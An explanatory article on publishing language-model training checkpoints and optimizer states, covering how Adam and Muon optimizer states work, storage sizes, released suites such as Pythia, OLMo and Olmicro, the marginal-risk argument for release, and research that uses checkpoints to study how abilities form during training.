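# Releasing training checkpoints and optimizer states: research value and risk

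## What a saved training state contains

A large language model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the final weights, meaning the weights at the end of training, and usually nothing else from the run. Anyone can then download the model, run it and train it further.

Training runs last for weeks and machines fail, so engineers save the weights at intervals. Each copy saved partway through is called an intermediate checkpoint. Engineers also save the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next change to the weights. Without it, a crashed run cannot resume exactly where it stopped. Most developers keep these files private, but a few have published some of them, notably EleutherAI for its Pythia models, the BigScience collaboration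 for BLOOM and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for its OLMo family. Researchers use them to study how models learn. The fear is that others could use them to undo a model's safeguards or recover private text from the training data. How realistic these risks are depends on what the files contain.

### From a batch of text to a finished model

The model reads training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. This is zero for a probability of one, about 0.7 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program averages the error over a batch of many passages, then computes the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would change that average. It then adjusts every weight slightly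 in the direction that lowers the error and fetches the next batch.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2. Each batch held 512 passages of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The first stage of training covered 5.93 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 1.4 million updates.

That first stage is pretraining, on a broad mix of sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training follows, on a smaller and more selective mix. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Ai2 then added a stage on long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in following instructions or refusing requests. Post-training adds that training. Olmo 3 was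 trained to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for everything up to the base model and about nine for post-training. Most checkpoints from a run like this therefore come from before any dedicated training in refusing requests.

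### The Adam update

The simplest update multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. It doesn't use gradients from earlier steps, so the current weights and the next batch determine the next step, and a file of weights would be nearly all anyone needed to continue the run.

Language-model developers rarely train this way. For years their standard method has been a version of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for every weight. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, the version now in common use is:

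$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

The optimizer does all of this separately for each weight. The first average, $m$, tracks which way the gradient has been pointing. The second, $v$, tracks how large the gradient has been, but not its sign, because it averages squares. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

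Dividing the average gradient, $\hat m$, by the square root of the average squared gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$, makes the step depend on how consistent the gradients are and hardly at all on their size. If a weight's gradient is 0.01 at every step, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 0.01, and the weight moves by the full learning rate. If the gradient alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, $\hat v$ is the same but the gradients nearly cancel in $\hat m$, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the weight moves about a nineteenth as far. Multiplying every gradient by a hundred changes neither result. Kingma and Ba call the ratio a signal-to-noise ratio, though they acknowledge that they are using the term loosely.

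The third line corrects a bias. Both averages start at zero, so early on they are too small. At the first step $m_1$ is only a tenth of $g_1$, and dividing by $1-0.9$ restores it. The correction fades quickly, and with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ it is under 1% by step 100. If someone restarts a run from the weights alone, however, the averages start again at zero, and the correction makes the ratio at the first step exactly plus or minus one for every weight (ignoring $\epsilon$). Every weight then moves by the full learning rate based on a single batch, whereas in an established run most gradients are noisy, so most steps are much smaller.

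The last term is weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value of $\lambda$ for language models. Many earlier implementations of Adam added this pull to the gradient, so it passed through both averages. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this makes weights with large gradients decay less than the rest, and introduced AdamW, which applies the decay outside the averages. The averages saved from AdamW therefore contain only gradients of the training error.

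A gradient from $k$ steps ago enters $m$ with weight $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^k$, so its influence shrinks by a constant factor at every step. By the usual rule of thumb, such an average spans $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is about 10 for $m$ with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and about 20 for $v$ with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common choice for language models. In both cases, a little over a third of the total weight lies further back than that, but a gradient from 100 steps ago has only 0.6% of the newest one's weight in $v$. Kingma and Ba's default for $\beta_2$ was 0.999, which stretches the span to about 1,000 steps, so the setting is worth checking before drawing conclusions about any particular file.

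An optimizer state therefore records only the last stretch of a run. At Olmo 3's batch size, 20 steps cover about 84 million tokens, or 0.0014% of pretraining. *ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shrinks checkpoints by storing only the change in the weights since the previous save. It does not try this with the averages, because by the next save, hundreds or thousands of steps later, the new averages have little to do with the old ones. This does not show whether anyone can recover the text of the last batches from the averages.

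### Muon keeps one average

Adam is no longer the automatic choice of optimizer. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon keeps a single buffer per matrix, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + g_t$. At each step, it computes an approximately orthonormal matrix from the buffer, which keeps the same directions but gives them all nearly equal strength, and subtracts a multiple of this matrix from the weights. It then discards the orthonormal matrix and saves only the buffer.

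A Muon state has no average of squared gradients. With $\mu = 0.95$, the default in PyTorch's *Muon* documentation, the buffer spans about 20 steps and keeps the signs of the gradients. In a 2.8-billion-parameter test model, Magakyan and colleagues found that one direction dominated each buffer they examined, often by a factor of ten or more. Muon handles only the matrices in a network's hidden layers. Embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and other remaining parameters still need an optimizer such as AdamW, so a saved state from a Muon run will normally contain both kinds of optimizer state.

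### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate $\eta_t$ changes over a run according to a plan. It climbs from zero during a short warm-up, while the averages are still unreliable, and falls later so that the weights can settle. In the common cosine schedule the fall after warm-up follows half a wave:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

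Here $t$ counts steps from the end of warm-up and $T$ is the planned length of the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter found that the schedule helps even though Adam already adjusts the step for each weight. In their image-classification tests, cosine decay clearly beat a fixed learning rate.

A cosine schedule requires choosing the right $T$ in advance. Ai2 planned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the curve to reach 5.93 trillion. It stopped the 32-billion-parameter run at 5.5 trillion, slightly before the learning rate reached its minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run will usually score worse than a model whose schedule ended at that point, because training was still updating its weights in large steps.

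The constant-then-decay schedule avoids some of this. After warm-up, the learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run, then drops over a short final stretch. The drop can start from any checkpoint in the flat part, so a single run can yield finished models trained for different lengths of time, and someone else can extend the flat part without guessing what $T$ was.

Later training stages have their own learning-rate schedules. Pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 ended at a rate of 0.00003. Mid-training began at about 0.0002, with no warm-up, and the rate then fell linearly to zero. Determining the learning rate at a given step therefore requires the training recipe as well as the step number.

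### What goes missing when only the weights are public

A full training state is everything needed to resume a run exactly. Training software already separates it from the weights. Thinking Machines' *Saving and Loading*, a guide to the company's training service, describes one command that saves the weights for running the model and a second, slower one that also saves the optimizer state so that training can fully resume. A complete training state includes slightly more than the weights and optimizer state.

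| Part | Purpose | If only the final weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | Running the model | Available |
| Weights, 32-bit | The copy that the optimizer updates | Usually lost to rounding |
| Adam's two averages, or Muon's buffer | Direction and size of the next step | Lost |
| Step count and learning-rate position | Size of the next step | Lost, but a published recipe can supply them |
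| Data position | Which batch comes next | Lost, but published data and their order can supply it |
| Random seeds | Shuffling and other chance choices | Lost, unless the recipe includes them |

The second row needs explaining. Most large runs compute in a 16-bit format to save time and memory, but Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains that the optimizer updates a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, which the software then rounds to 16 bits for the next computation. The 32-bit copy lets small updates add up when 16-bit rounding would erase them. In the 16-bit format that BLOOM used, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At the learning rate where Olmo 3's pretraining ended, a typical update to a weight is at most 0.00003, so a weight of 0.02 would round back to its old value in that format.

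Documentation can supply most of the information in the table's lower rows. For the first OLMo models, *OLMo* (2024) states that outsiders can reconstruct the data order and the contents of every batch from the released files. No training recipe contains the averages, but someone with the weights, the data and the order could approximate them by computing gradients on the preceding hundred or so batches while holding the weights fixed. The result should be close, since weights change little over so few steps, but it will not be exact, and the method is impossible without the training data.

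*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training* (2026) includes an experiment that used nearly the whole list. The researchers took OLMo-2 7B at step 925,000, restored its optimizer state, and continued with the original data stream and learning-rate schedule. Then they mixed in new specialist text for 100 steps. Because nothing else changed, the experiment approximates what the model would have learned from that text if it had appeared during the real run.

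A training state saved on a large cluster can be hard to load elsewhere because the software splits it across hundreds of processors. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ai2's training code addresses this. Each saved piece records its place in the complete 32-bit array, so a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines.

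### How large the files are

The published 16-bit copy takes 2 bytes per weight. The 32-bit copy takes 4 more, and Adam's two averages, which training software normally keeps at 32 bits, take 4 each. A full state therefore takes 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the published copy. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the weights take 5.4 GB and the full state about 38 GB. Muon keeps only one buffer, which lowers the total to about 10 bytes per weight, or 27 GB, plus a little for the parts that AdamW handles. Engineers can also compress the averages. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) cites earlier work that stored Adam's averages in 8 bits, about a quarter of the usual space.

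For BLOOM's 176 billion parameters, the same arithmetic gives 352 GB for the weights and 2.46 TB for the full checkpoint. BigScience reported 329 GB and 2.3 TB. The difference is probably due to units, since the predictions become 328 GB and 2.24 TB in binary gigabytes and terabytes (powers of 1,024). The download page for BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states* lists 2.51 TB, about 2% above the decimal prediction.

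Those sizes are for a single save, and studying a training run requires many. Li and colleagues estimate that the 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, take up about 11 TB and cost $5,000 a month to store. That size looks low for full states. It works out to 6 bytes per weight, as if the averages were stored at 16 bits. At 14 bytes per weight, the series would take up about 26 TB, while the weights alone would need under 4 TB. Cost is one reason a developer might publish many checkpoints but few or no optimizer states.

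### The baseline for comparison

Anyone who has a model's final weights can already run it in private, fine-tune it for any purpose, including removing its refusals, and test whether a given text was in its training data. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. Counting these dangers against a release of checkpoints would count them twice. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, which here means the risk that a release adds beyond what the final weights already allow. An extra file can add risk by making a new kind of misuse possible or by making an existing kind easier or more reliable. A file that does neither has no marginal risk, even if the misuse is severe.

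A benefit or risk of releasing checkpoints and optimizer state counts only to the extent that it goes beyond what the public final weights already allow. An experiment that works equally well on the final weights is no reason to publish anything more. The comparison also depends on what else the developer has released. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data, so a method for extracting training text from its checkpoints would expose little that was secret, but the same method could do real damage to a developer that trained on private records.

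## Who has published checkpoints and optimizer states

Most of the language-model checkpoints that outsiders can study come from a small group of non-profit labs and public research projects. Optimizer states are rarer, and developers who published them often did so for only one model in a family or one point in a training run.

### The first releases, 2021 and 2022

Each training run starts from random weights and shuffles its data, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models, and a finding from one may be an accident. To address this, Google researchers released MultiBERTs in 2021, a set of 25 versions of BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, each trained with a different random seed. For five of the runs, they also released 28 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 20,000 steps at first and every 100,000 later. The same year, a Stanford group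 released ten runs of the small and medium GPT-2 models, with 600 checkpoints for each run according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

Larger models followed in 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The group published the weights from every 1,000th step, hoping to help research, and offered the finished model with or without optimizer states. A copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the sizes as 268 GB with them and 39 GB without, close to the sevenfold difference expected at 14 bytes per weight.

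BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, came out in July 2022. It is larger than any later model covered here that has published intermediate checkpoints. BigScience published BLOOM's intermediate checkpoints and, separately, its optimizer states. The optimizer download is about the size of one complete save, so outsiders can resume training from one point but can't follow the optimizer through the run.

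The licence is also unusual because it forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or spreading falsehoods to harm people, and explicitly includes checkpoints and optimizer states in its definition of "Model". Someone who downloads only those files is therefore under the same restrictions as someone who downloads the finished weights.

### Pythia and its extra seeds

EleutherAI designed Pythia (2023) for scientific research, with a stated focus on how models work internally, and high benchmark scores were not a design goal. The original suite has 16 models, two in each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed. According to *pythia 70m*, EleutherAI's description of the smallest model, all eight sizes were trained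 on the same data in the same order. A researcher can therefore compare two sizes at step 50,000 and attribute the difference to size.

Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in all. The 154 checkpoints are the random starting weights, ten saves at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one save every 1,000 steps. The early saves are closer together because a model changes fastest at the beginning of training.

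For the 1-billion-parameter model, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains the raw training files, including Adam's moving averages, at all 154 saved steps. This is a much fuller record than BLOOM's single saved optimizer state, but if each state reflects about 20 steps of gradients, the 154 states together cover only about 2% of the run.

The original suite had only one run per size, the same problem MultiBERTs had addressed. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore trained five of the sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. The 45 runs produced 6,930 new checkpoints, 154 per run. They also published the shuffled data for every seed. Because of the cost of computing, they chose more seeds and closely spaced checkpoints over larger models.

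### Other suites, 2023 to 2025

LLM360, a project of two companies and a university in Abu Dhabi, began in December 2023 with the argument that a model released as final weights alone leaves other researchers to rediscover how it came about. Its first model, the 7-billion-parameter Amber, came with 360 checkpoints and the matching training data. A 65-billion-parameter model called K2 followed in 2024. (It has no connection with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.)

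DataDecide, which Ai2 released in April 2025, tests whether small experiments can show a developer which training data to buy or collect for a large run. Ai2 trained 1,050 models, using 25 data mixes, 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. The release includes more than 30,000 checkpoints, the most of any release covered here.

Two other releases from 2025 were meant to be competitive models as well as research objects. In July, Hugging Face published SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. In September, a group of Swiss public institutions published Apertus in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with intermediate checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild its training data.

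### OLMo, 2024 to 2025

Ai2 has published more of its training runs than any other developer of models this size. Ai2 released the first OLMo models in February 2024. Its *Open Language Model* promised more than 500 checkpoints per model, one for every 1,000 steps, so that academics could study language models together. According to Ai2's instructions for the code, each checkpoint folder contains one file for the model, one for the optimizer and one for the state of the training program. Anyone with enough hardware could resume training by passing the folder's address to the training script.

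Ai2 released OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in November 2024 and added a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. According to the OLMo documentation, Ai2 provides checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps for both training stages. Ai2 ran the second stage of the 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights to get the finished model. The averaged weights did not come directly from an optimizer, so they have no optimizer state of their own, and a researcher who wants to resume training exactly has to go back to one of the three runs.

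Ai2 gave its fullest explanation for releasing checkpoints with Olmo 3 in November 2025. Ettinger and colleagues describe final weights as a snapshot that leaves out the context people need to change a model. They argue that many useful changes require adding specialist knowledge partway through development, which is impossible with only the final weights. They therefore published the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency, including those for post-training, a stage Pythia never had.

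### Olmicro

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, effectively a successor to Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. All five use the same architecture and training recipe. In each model, four out of every five layers are recurrent, meaning they keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text, and the fifth accesses the earlier tokens directly.

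Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the five model sizes and three training stages. They are 1,000 steps apart, except in the long-document stage of the four smaller models, where they are 5,000 steps apart. According to the download page, Ai2's *Olmicro*, every checkpoint comes with the "full training state". The release also includes the data, code, logs and evaluation results, plus some shorter runs that compare architectures.

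The main argument for replacing Pythia is that it is old. Its largest model scores at about chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at once. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, adds that the same model solves under 5% of the school mathematics problems in a common test, and that Pythia has only one training stage where current models have several. Pythia solves too few of these problems for researchers to use it to study how a model learns to solve them.

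Newer small models are better, but most come as final weights only. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models were trained partly to imitate larger ones, so a comparison between sizes also reflects the larger models' influence. PyTorchKR lists the strong, fully open models as Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus. These start at around 7 billion parameters, which makes pretraining experiments expensive. Ai2 reports that researchers had asked for something they could study on modest hardware. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, while the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

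Olmicro also differs from Pythia in how training data scales with model size. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 26 tokens per parameter for the largest and nearly 16,000 for the 70-million-parameter model (excluding embeddings). Ai2 fixed the ratio for Olmicro at 2,000 tokens per parameter, so pretraining ranges from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Every model then gets 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 100 billion of long documents. This makes the sizes comparable as finished models, and a trend line through the four smaller ones predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. However, the largest model was trained on more than eight times as much text as the smallest over all three stages, so size and data increase together.

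Optimizer states matter more when a training run carries them from one stage to the next, and Olmo 3 did this, according to PyTorchKR. In Olmicro, the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage loads only the weights and starts a new optimizer. A researcher can therefore begin mid-training from any pretraining checkpoint, much as Ai2 did, without the optimizer file. The file is needed only to resume exactly within a stage.

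Ai2 post-trained some of the models and reports that the largest reached 77.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It did not publish the post-trained models or the post-training code, so Olmicro contains no checkpoints from refusal training.

### The releases side by side

| Release | Date | Largest model | Checkpoints and spacing | Optimizer states | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
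| MultiBERTs | 2021 | 110M | 28 for each of 5 runs; every 20,000, then 100,000 steps | No | No | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 20B | 150; every 1,000 steps | Finished model | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176B | Selected steps | About one save | Partly, on request | Use restrictions |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 12B | 154 per model; doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 | Every save of the 1B model | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
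| LLM360 | December 2023 | 65B (2024) | 360 for Amber | Not in main download | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| OLMo 1 | February 2024 | 7B | Over 500 per model; every 1,000 steps | Yes, with later gaps | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 | 32B (2025) | Every 1,000 steps, with gaps | In Ai2's own format | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| PolyPythias | March 2025 | 410M | 154 per run | Not in main download | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
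| DataDecide | April 2025 | 1B | Over 30,000 in all | Not in main download | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 3B | Every 40,000 steps | Not in main download | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 70B | Series through pretraining | Not in main download | Scripts to rebuild it | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32B | All stages, but none from early pretraining | Not in main download | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
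| Olmicro | November 2026 | 2.7B | 1,707 in all; mostly every 1,000 steps | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |

"Main download" means the Hugging Face page where most users get the model. The Apache 2.0 licence allows any use, including commercial use, so BLOOM is the only entry whose terms restrict how people may use its checkpoints.

### Gaps that users run into

A release announcement does not reliably show which files work. In February 2025 a researcher wanted to continue training the original OLMo-7B from its early checkpoints, including their optimizer states, but found that the published links did not lead to those files. The researcher reported the problem in *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)* (rahuln, 2025), issue 796 in Ai2's OLMo repository on GitHub. An Ai2 engineer replied that someone had deleted the files by mistake, and by 2 March had restored the first five checkpoints.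 The researcher then pointed out that the list of links began only at step 5,000, and the engineer promised the earlier ones within the week. A year after one of the most open releases of its time, outsiders could not resume the run from much of the published series.

Format is another obstacle. Pythia's raw files are in the format of the software that trained it, and EleutherAI directs anyone who just wants to run the model to a separate set of converted weights. Early OLMo users had converted weights for only some checkpoints. A user asked Ai2 in *Intermediate checkpoints for HF model* (przvl) to convert the rest because checkpoints were hard to compare otherwise. Ai2 later converted almost all checkpoints of a newer 7-billion-parameter version.

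The gaps that matter most are at the start of training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the part of Pythia that turns its internal state into words reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, roughly steps 512 to 1,600. Even Pythia has only one save well inside that period, at step 1,000. Olmicro's regular spacing also gives one save there if the reorganisation happens at similar steps, but it lacks Pythia's ten saves from before step 1,000. SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart, so its first one after the start comes at nearly thirty times the token count at which Pythia's reorganisation ends. Olmo 3 has no early checkpoints from its first stage.

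A developer can fill such a gap afterwards, but only approximately. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* offers checkpoints for every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. Ai2 made them after the original run had ended, by restarting the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the same random weights. It warns that they are not identical to the originals, because large training runs do not repeat exactly even with the same starting point, and suggests comparing the two series where they overlap, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The official download therefore appears to have had a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps in this stretch, although the documentation gives a spacing of 1,000.

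### What most open-weight developers keep back

These releases are exceptions. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) sorts developers by what they publish. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu release trained weights. EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project also release training data and code. Nvidia falls in between, releasing much but not all of its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

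Some developers hold back even the base model. OpenAI released only the post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Alibaba did the same with the largest Qwen3 models earlier that year. The marginal risk of releasing a late pretraining checkpoint depends on whether the base model is already public. If it is, the checkpoint is a slightly worse version of something anyone can download, whereas if it isn't, the checkpoint would be the first public copy of the model from before it was trained to refuse requests.

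Some research checkpoints also stay private. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B from different seeds and analysed 21 checkpoints. It would have been a larger-scale counterpart to their own suite, but nobody outside the project can use it.

Developers who withhold checkpoints rarely explain why. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's training details in 2023, but GPT-4 was a closed model and the statement did not mention checkpoints specifically. Storage costs are a plausible reason for some developers, but they don't explain why a company would host a finished model with hundreds of billions of parameters and not its base model, which is the same size. Developers who publish checkpoints explain their reasons at length. Ai2, for example, argues that its open files have let independent researchers find problems that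 would have stayed hidden in a closed system, such as unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

### How far the suites are from the strongest open models

The strongest open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

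Models with published checkpoints lag much further behind. When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it said the 32-billion-parameter version narrowed the gap to Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba had published seven months earlier. A year later, PyTorchKR still counted Olmo 3 among the best fully open models in its summary of the Olmicro report. Olmicro is not an attempt to close this gap. Its largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, about level with SmolLM3's 56.7.

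The models in the table are also much smaller than Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and which Moonshot AI published as weights in July 2025. BLOOM is the largest in the table, but its optimizer states come from about one save and its design dates from 2022. Apertus, at 70 billion parameters, is the largest with a series of optimizer states through pretraining. Kimi K2 is roughly fourteen times as large as Apertus and 370 times as large as the largest Olmicro. Ai2's accurate prediction across Olmicro's sizes extended the trend only about twofold, from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters.

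## Studying how abilities form during training

Researchers mostly use checkpoint suites to find out when a model acquires an ability and what changes inside it at that point. They choose a test, run it on one checkpoint after another and plot the result against the training step. The test may be a set of questions, or a measurement of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. If $a(t)$ is the accuracy at step $t$, a common way to date an ability is to take the first checkpoint that passes a fixed threshold $\theta$:

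$$t^* = \min\{t : a(t) > \theta\}$$

The final weights capture a model only at the end of training. Researchers can use them to test whether the model can do a task and to study how it does it, but they may not be able to tell whether it learned the task early or late in training. A structure that formed early and later dissolved may also leave no trace in the final weights.

### Induction heads

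Transformers, the standard design for language models, contain attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens at each position in a text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied a type called the induction head. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. These heads appeared abruptly early in training, and the models became much better at using information in their prompts at about the same time. Olsson's group put the change at about 2.5 billion tokens of training, which Pythia reaches near step 1,200.

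Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) describe a test for induction heads in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed it in the first. Because the tokens are random, memorised text cannot explain a high score.

A language model's word probabilities predict how long people take to read each word. These predictions improve early in training, then level off or get worse. Earlier work found the turning point near 2 billion tokens in every Pythia size, which suggested that it depended on the amount of training text. But induction heads also appear around then in Pythia, and all its sizes share one batch size, so the published checkpoints revealed the pattern but could not separate the two explanations. Aoyama and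 Wilcox therefore trained new, small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes. The heads then appeared at different token counts, and the turning point moved with them in three of the four sets of reading data. Training that suppressed the heads also reduced the later decline. Switching off single heads in already trained models gave mixed results, so the heads may change what the model learns next without directly worsening the predictions.

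### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints per model on all 91 tasks, using Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360 models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

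Researchers ranked the tasks for each model by the first checkpoint with over 80% accuracy, then compared the rankings between models. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the 45 pairs of models averaged 0.81, and the lowest pair scored 0.64. All the models learned copying early. Changes of letter case and word form followed, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally the harder composite tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it combined.

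The average overstates the agreement, which holds only for fixed thresholds and dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues dated each skill by when a model reached a fraction of its own best score. They prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still being bad at the task. That is reasonable, but it means the result is about when models become competent, which may differ from when they improve fastest. They also put all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking, so part of the agreement is about which tasks are too hard for small models. The checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so the study could not determine the order of skills learned in the first few billion tokens, including any that depend on induction heads.

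Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied that early period in finer detail in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They compared the probabilities that models give to words with how often those words, and sequences of up to five words, appear in the training text. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, the models' predictions first resembled word frequency, then two-word counts, then counts of longer sequences, moving away from the simpler counts along the way. Word frequency, sequence counts and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

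They wanted to know whether this depended on the transformer design, but knew of no public checkpoints for the main alternatives. They therefore trained 18 small models, six each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV (the last two carry a running summary of earlier text). Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of all 18 correlated at 0.93 or higher. But much of next-word prediction is routine, so a high correlation over ordinary words is weak evidence that the models agree on the rare words that decide a difficult answer. These runs also stopped after about 2 billion tokens. Researchers can now check whether the similarity lasts by using the far longer training record of Olmicro, whose layers are mostly recurrent.

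### Following features inside the network

Test scores can show when an ability appears, but not the internal mechanism behind it. Single activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from thousands, and many of these features match something recognisable, such as plural nouns. However, autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two unmatched lists of features, with no indication of which feature in the later list developed from which feature in the earlier one.

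In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by starting each autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia, features for a single token, such as "century", were present at the first checkpoint, before any training. This shows little more than that even a random network produces similar activations for the same token. Features for a concept shared by several words formed later, and mostly gradually. A feature's direction, the pattern of activations that represents it, kept drifting after the feature's meaning had settled and became stable only late in the run.

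Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, which fits one shared list of features to several checkpoints at once. To see which features mattered for grammar, they estimated how much the model's lead for the correct verb form would change if they set a feature to zero. Writing $E_i^{(1)}$ and $E_i^{(2)}$ for feature $i$'s effect at an earlier and a later checkpoint, they computed

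$$R_i = \frac{|E_i^{(2)}|}{|E_i^{(1)}| + |E_i^{(2)}|}$$

A value near 0 means the feature mattered only at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it mattered only at the later one. With three checkpoints, each feature gets three shares that add up to 1.

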